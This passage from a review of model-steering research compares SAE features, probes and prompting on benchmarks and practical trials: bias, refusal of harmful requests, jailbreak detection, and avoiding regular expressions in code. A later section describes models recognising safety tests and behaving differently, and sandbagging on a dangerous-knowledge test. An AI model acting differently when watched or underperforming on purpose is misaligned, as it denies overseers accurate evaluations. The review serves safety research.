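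The saving depends on the correlation r between the two methods' scores across concepts. With standard deviation s and a true gap d, the number of concepts is

C = 2(1 − r)(z · s / d)²

where z is 1.96 or 2.80, as above. For s = 0.221 and d = 0.05, this gives:

| Correlation between methods | Concepts for a measured gap of 0.05 to be significant | Concepts for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 |
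|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 150 | 306 |
| 0.3 | 105 | 214 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 153 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 92 |

With ten answers per concept, the correlation between the two methods' scores is unlikely to be much above 0.7. Even if every concept were equally hard for both methods, noise in their answers would limit the correlation to about 0.20²/0.24² ≈ 0.7, unless using the same requests made the noise similar for both.

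These numbers are optimistic for most AxBench methods. AxBench reports five answers per concept, which raises the expected standard deviation to √(0.20² + 0.43²/5) ≈ 0.28 even for a method as consistent as FLAS. Scores will vary more for a method whose answers often score zero. At a standard deviation of 0.4, an unpaired comparison would need about 1,000 concepts to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05.

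HyperSteer leads prompting on the AxBench leaderboard by 0.011 on the smaller model and 0.016 on the larger one. With 500 concepts and a standard deviation of 0.28, an unpaired difference between two mean scores has a standard error of about 0.018, so neither lead is distinguishable from zero. The gap of 0.30 between ReFT-r1 and DiffMean is distinguishable from zero under any reasonable estimate of the error.

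A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval without assuming a particular distribution. An experimenter draws 500 concepts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, keeps both methods' scores for each, and calculates the average difference. After doing this several thousand times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The interval will be too narrow if they draw individual answers instead of whole concepts with all their answers.

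Comparing many methods creates more chances for a false finding. AxBench's twelve methods form 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about three significant differences on average. Choosing the important comparisons in advance avoids most of this problem.

Finally, a confidence interval reflects only the variation that the experimenters sampled. On 50 climate questions, Pan and colleagues measured a net steering effect of 15.3 points for their corrected vectors. Prompting scored 12.6 when the prompt asked the model to emphasise a value, 21.5 when it also described the value, and 29.2 when it gave the model a persona. On the full 200 questions, they compared their vectors only with the first of these prompts and found no significant difference (p = 0.23). That test accounts for variation between questions but not between prompts, which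 changed the score by up to 16.6 points on the 50 questions.

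## Do the rankings hold in practical tasks?

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into an unrelated answer, such as lighthouses into advice about coffee stains. Few developers need this in practice, but they do want to make a model less biased, stop it from helping criminals, or see how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for this kind of control as weak if it consists of a few selected examples, and as strong only if a study uses matched baselines and also checks robustness, side effects and whether the control lasts. The best-known practical trials fall short of that standard in different ways.

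### Making a model less biased

Five months after the Golden Gate Claude demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, none of the features reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU exam questions much. Outside this range, accuracy fell sharply.

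Even within the safe range, features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13% on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed it by only 3.9%. The gender feature might well have scored highly on AxBench if steering with it made the model write about gender bias, but a developer would want it to make the model's answers less biased.

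Two features reduced bias with little or no loss of accuracy. Raising "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. "Neutrality and Impartiality" also tended to lower bias in all nine categories, with a slight loss of accuracy. The researchers picked these two from 29 after seeing the results, so the reductions may be somewhat exaggerated. Chance alone is unlikely to explain them, though, because the scores fell across so many categories.

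The study didn't compare SAE features with DiffMean. In a small experiment on abortion and immigration questions, prompts were about as effective and as precise as features. In later work on open models, none of the methods that Siu and colleagues tried did much to reduce bias.

### Making a model refuse harmful requests

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and collected the SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, fewer than 100 in all. They then clamped candidate features to 12 and found that feature 22373 worked best at raising refusals on other harmful requests.

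They compared it with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that advised the model to consider safety. They also tried attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on that instruction. The multi-turn attacks start innocently and lead the model towards a harmful answer over several messages. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
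|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| SAE feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| SAE feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

With the feature clamped at 10, the model refused 32 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 35 points more of the harmless ones. The feature made the model more likely to refuse in general, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The system prompt had a similar but smaller effect, adding 11 points for harmful requests and 12 for harmless ones. On a second set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the prompt caused more false refusals than the feature did, 55.2% compared with 36.4% at the same clamp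 value.

Steering did more harm to general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to the ability tests, so the steered model was getting more questions wrong. On MMLU, it picked option C far more often than any other. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy could cause even larger losses, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore isn't specific to safety features. Refusal steering also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

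The study included no random feature or DiffMean vector, so we can't tell how much of this damage any edit of that size would have caused. In August 2026, *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues) added a random-feature control. Its team, which is not the one behind FaithSteer-BENCH, wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. In one, someone running a film's crowdfunding campaign asks how to make a single backer's cash look like many small donations. The team revised the requests to draw more harmful answers from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, so the model's high starting rate of harmful answers is partly due to that revision.

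Their method, REINS, edits two sets of SAE features. For each prompt, it finds the features that most support the start of the unsteered answer and sets them to zero. It also raises features that are more active in refusals than in ordinary or harmful answers, but only at the beginning of the response:

z′ = 0 for features that support the harmful answer

z′ = z + b for refusal features, in the first few tokens

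A variant called REINS-Gate applies these edits only to prompts that look harmful. It averages the SAE feature activations over a prompt's tokens to get a vector v, and switches steering on if

cos(v, w) ≥ τ

where w contains the largest differences between the average v of harmful prompts and that of other prompts. This makes w a trimmed DiffMean vector for SAE features, used as a detector. The threshold τ limits how often the gate opens for harmless prompts.

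The table again gives percentages. Collapsed text is output too degenerate to count as an answer, and the last column measures unintended changes to the model's output on other prompts.

| Method | Harmful answers | Coherent refusals | Collapsed text | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Unintended changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Random SAE features | 90.4 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 1.0 |
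| O'Brien and colleagues' method | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 6.2 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| REINS-Gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 0.1 |

O'Brien and colleagues' method cut harmful answers by 25 points without increasing refusals. Most of the drop came from collapsed text, so anyone counting only harmful answers would have mistaken damage to the model's output for an improvement in safety. REINS mostly replaced harmful answers with refusals, and the gate removed nearly all of its side effects.

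The random features did nothing, which suggests that the choice of features matters. But they changed only 1% of other outputs, compared with 26% for REINS, so the random edit was probably much weaker. Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A stricter control would make the random edit as large as the REINS edit. The main comparison also leaves out prompting and ordinary DiffMean vectors, so it shows that REINS beats other SAE methods but not that using an SAE is the best method.

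### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The clearest reported win for SAEs came from Benchify, a company that used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find bugs. Benchify wanted the tests written without regular expressions, which are formulas for matching patterns in text, but the model kept using them. In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on Python code and coding instructions, and reported that SAE features beat the baselines. Training took about nine hours on an A100 graphics processor, so an SAE for one domain can take little compute to train.

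*Sam Marks's Shortform* describes the comparison. Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers, and had given up on both. Its instructions were so long that fixing the regular expressions in the prompt made the model break other rules. Karvonen and his co-workers also tested directions from supervised probes, which they trained on examples they had collected. Their SAE edit shifted activations in proportion to how active the chosen features were, so it changed nothing at tokens where those features were inactive.

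Marks suggested that the result came about because clean training examples were hard to collect and the SAE edit had fewer side effects than the alternatives. He was surprised that the edit gave finer control than prompting, and guessed that larger models would follow the original instructions anyway. He also thought there was about a 30% chance that the team had just been unlucky with its probe data.

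A reader of his post proposed a simpler baseline: check the output with a program and generate it again if it contains a regular expression. The team hadn't tested this. If a model breaks one rule in 10% of its answers, it needs 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 attempts on average to produce an answer that follows the rule. With 20 such rules, broken independently, it needs 1/0.9²⁰ ≈ 8.2 attempts to follow them all. Retrying would therefore take little extra compute for regular expressions alone, but much more for a long list of rules. Benchify didn't put the SAE system into production at the time because it was working on other things.

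*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) counts this as one of relatively few cases where SAEs helped with a real task, and notes that each of those studies covers a single example.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs failed a practical test of detection, which involved no steering. They wanted to recognise prompts with harmful intent even when the user added a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). They trained detectors at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and tested them on new datasets with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They expected a detector built from a few SAE features to do well because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

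Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, reaching an AUROC above 0.999 on the new data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to discard useful information, since a linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new data.

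SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, because it could no longer learn them.

The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say this result alone wouldn't have been enough, and cite AxBench among several other negative findings that contributed. They describe Sieve's setting as somewhat niche or contrived, because "is a regex" is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour in models.

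If a linear probe can recognise harmful intent almost perfectly, as in their result, it might also work as the gate in REINS-Gate without any SAE. The datasets differ, so this would need testing on the disguised requests.

### Steering a model during safety tests

Laboratories have since used steering to try to stop models from recognising safety tests, an aim that AxBench doesn't cover. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A prompt can't easily solve this, because telling a model it isn't being tested brings up the subject of tests.

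Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, includes work on inhibiting the model's awareness of being evaluated. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers found that this awareness increased during the later stages of training. SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often over the same period. The researchers then steered the model along these features as part of their pre-release checks.

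*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) identified a linear direction for test awareness in open reasoning models and steered the models towards or away from it. The steering changed how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models, so a laboratory can't assume that lower test awareness always leads to less safe behaviour.

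Steering may also reveal sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to detect test awareness in Llama-3.3-70B, and SAE features to uncover sandbagging on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Nguyen's poster, *Probing and steering evaluation awareness*, reports that steering against these features recovered part of the model's true ability, and lists baselines among the study's limitations.

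The missing baselines matter a great deal here. In a related experiment, *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, the same model answered 58.6% of the WMDP questions correctly with a normal system prompt and 15.6% with one that made it sandbag. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. An edit that merely confused the model until it guessed would therefore seem to recover

(25 − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6) ≈ 22%

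of its hidden ability. The experimenters themselves raise the question of whether features related to evaluation or deception would do better than random ones. A random edit of the same size would answer it.

The same ambiguity affects tests of bad behaviour. If a model acts worse after a laboratory suppresses its awareness of being tested, the edit may have exposed how the model normally behaves or damaged the training that keeps it safe. Random edits help separate these explanations, but they can't rule out that the chosen features do more than represent awareness of a test.

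### Would AxBench have predicted the results?

AxBench appeared in 2025, after the studies of bias, refusal and regular expressions, so it can only be checked against them in hindsight.

| Aim | Order suggested by AxBench | Order in the practical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Less social bias | Prompting above SAE features | About equal, in a small experiment |
| Refusing single harmful requests | Prompting above SAE features | SAE feature first, with more false refusals on one of two tests |
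| Resisting multi-turn attacks | Prompting above SAE features | Prompting slightly ahead, with almost no loss of ability |
| Code without regular expressions | Prompting, then SAE features, then probes | SAE features above both |
| Detecting harmful intent | Probes above SAE features | Probes above SAE features |
| Less awareness of tests | No clear prediction | No comparison with prompting or DiffMean |

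AxBench's detection ranking held for harmful intent, where the linear probe also beat the SAE features. The steering ranking that Wu and colleagues published was less reliable, since it would have discouraged people from trying an SAE on Benchify's problem. The SAE beat the probes there, which is less surprising because linear probes also steered worse than SAE features on AxBench.

The more successful uses of steering share a few features, some better supported than others. The best supported is applying the edit only when it is needed, because Ding, Xu and colleagues tested the same edit with and without a gate that does this. The gate lowered the refusal rate by one percentage point and restored almost all the accuracy lost to the ungated edit. Gating requires the model's activations on prompts that need steering to differ from those on other prompts, and they were not distinct enough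 when Siu and colleagues tried conditional steering against bias.

A narrow target, such as regular expressions, probably helps too, but it isn't enough. Clamping the philosophy feature on every token ruined unrelated answers, even though philosophy is a fairly narrow topic. The lack of an adequate prompt is a reason to try steering on Benchify's code or on test awareness, but it doesn't explain why steering would work.

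AxBench can't measure the benefit of a gate, because the concept should appear in the response to every request in its steering track. Its original version also tests only adding a concept, whereas most of these practical aims involve removing something.

None of the main comparisons in these trials includes ReFT-r1, LoReFT or LoRA, so there is no evidence on whether the methods just below prompting on AxBench would keep their ranks. Performance on a practical task may not follow the AxBench order, even for the same vector and model. For instance, the RePS vector scored below prompting at adding concepts but above it when users told the model to ignore the developer's instructions.
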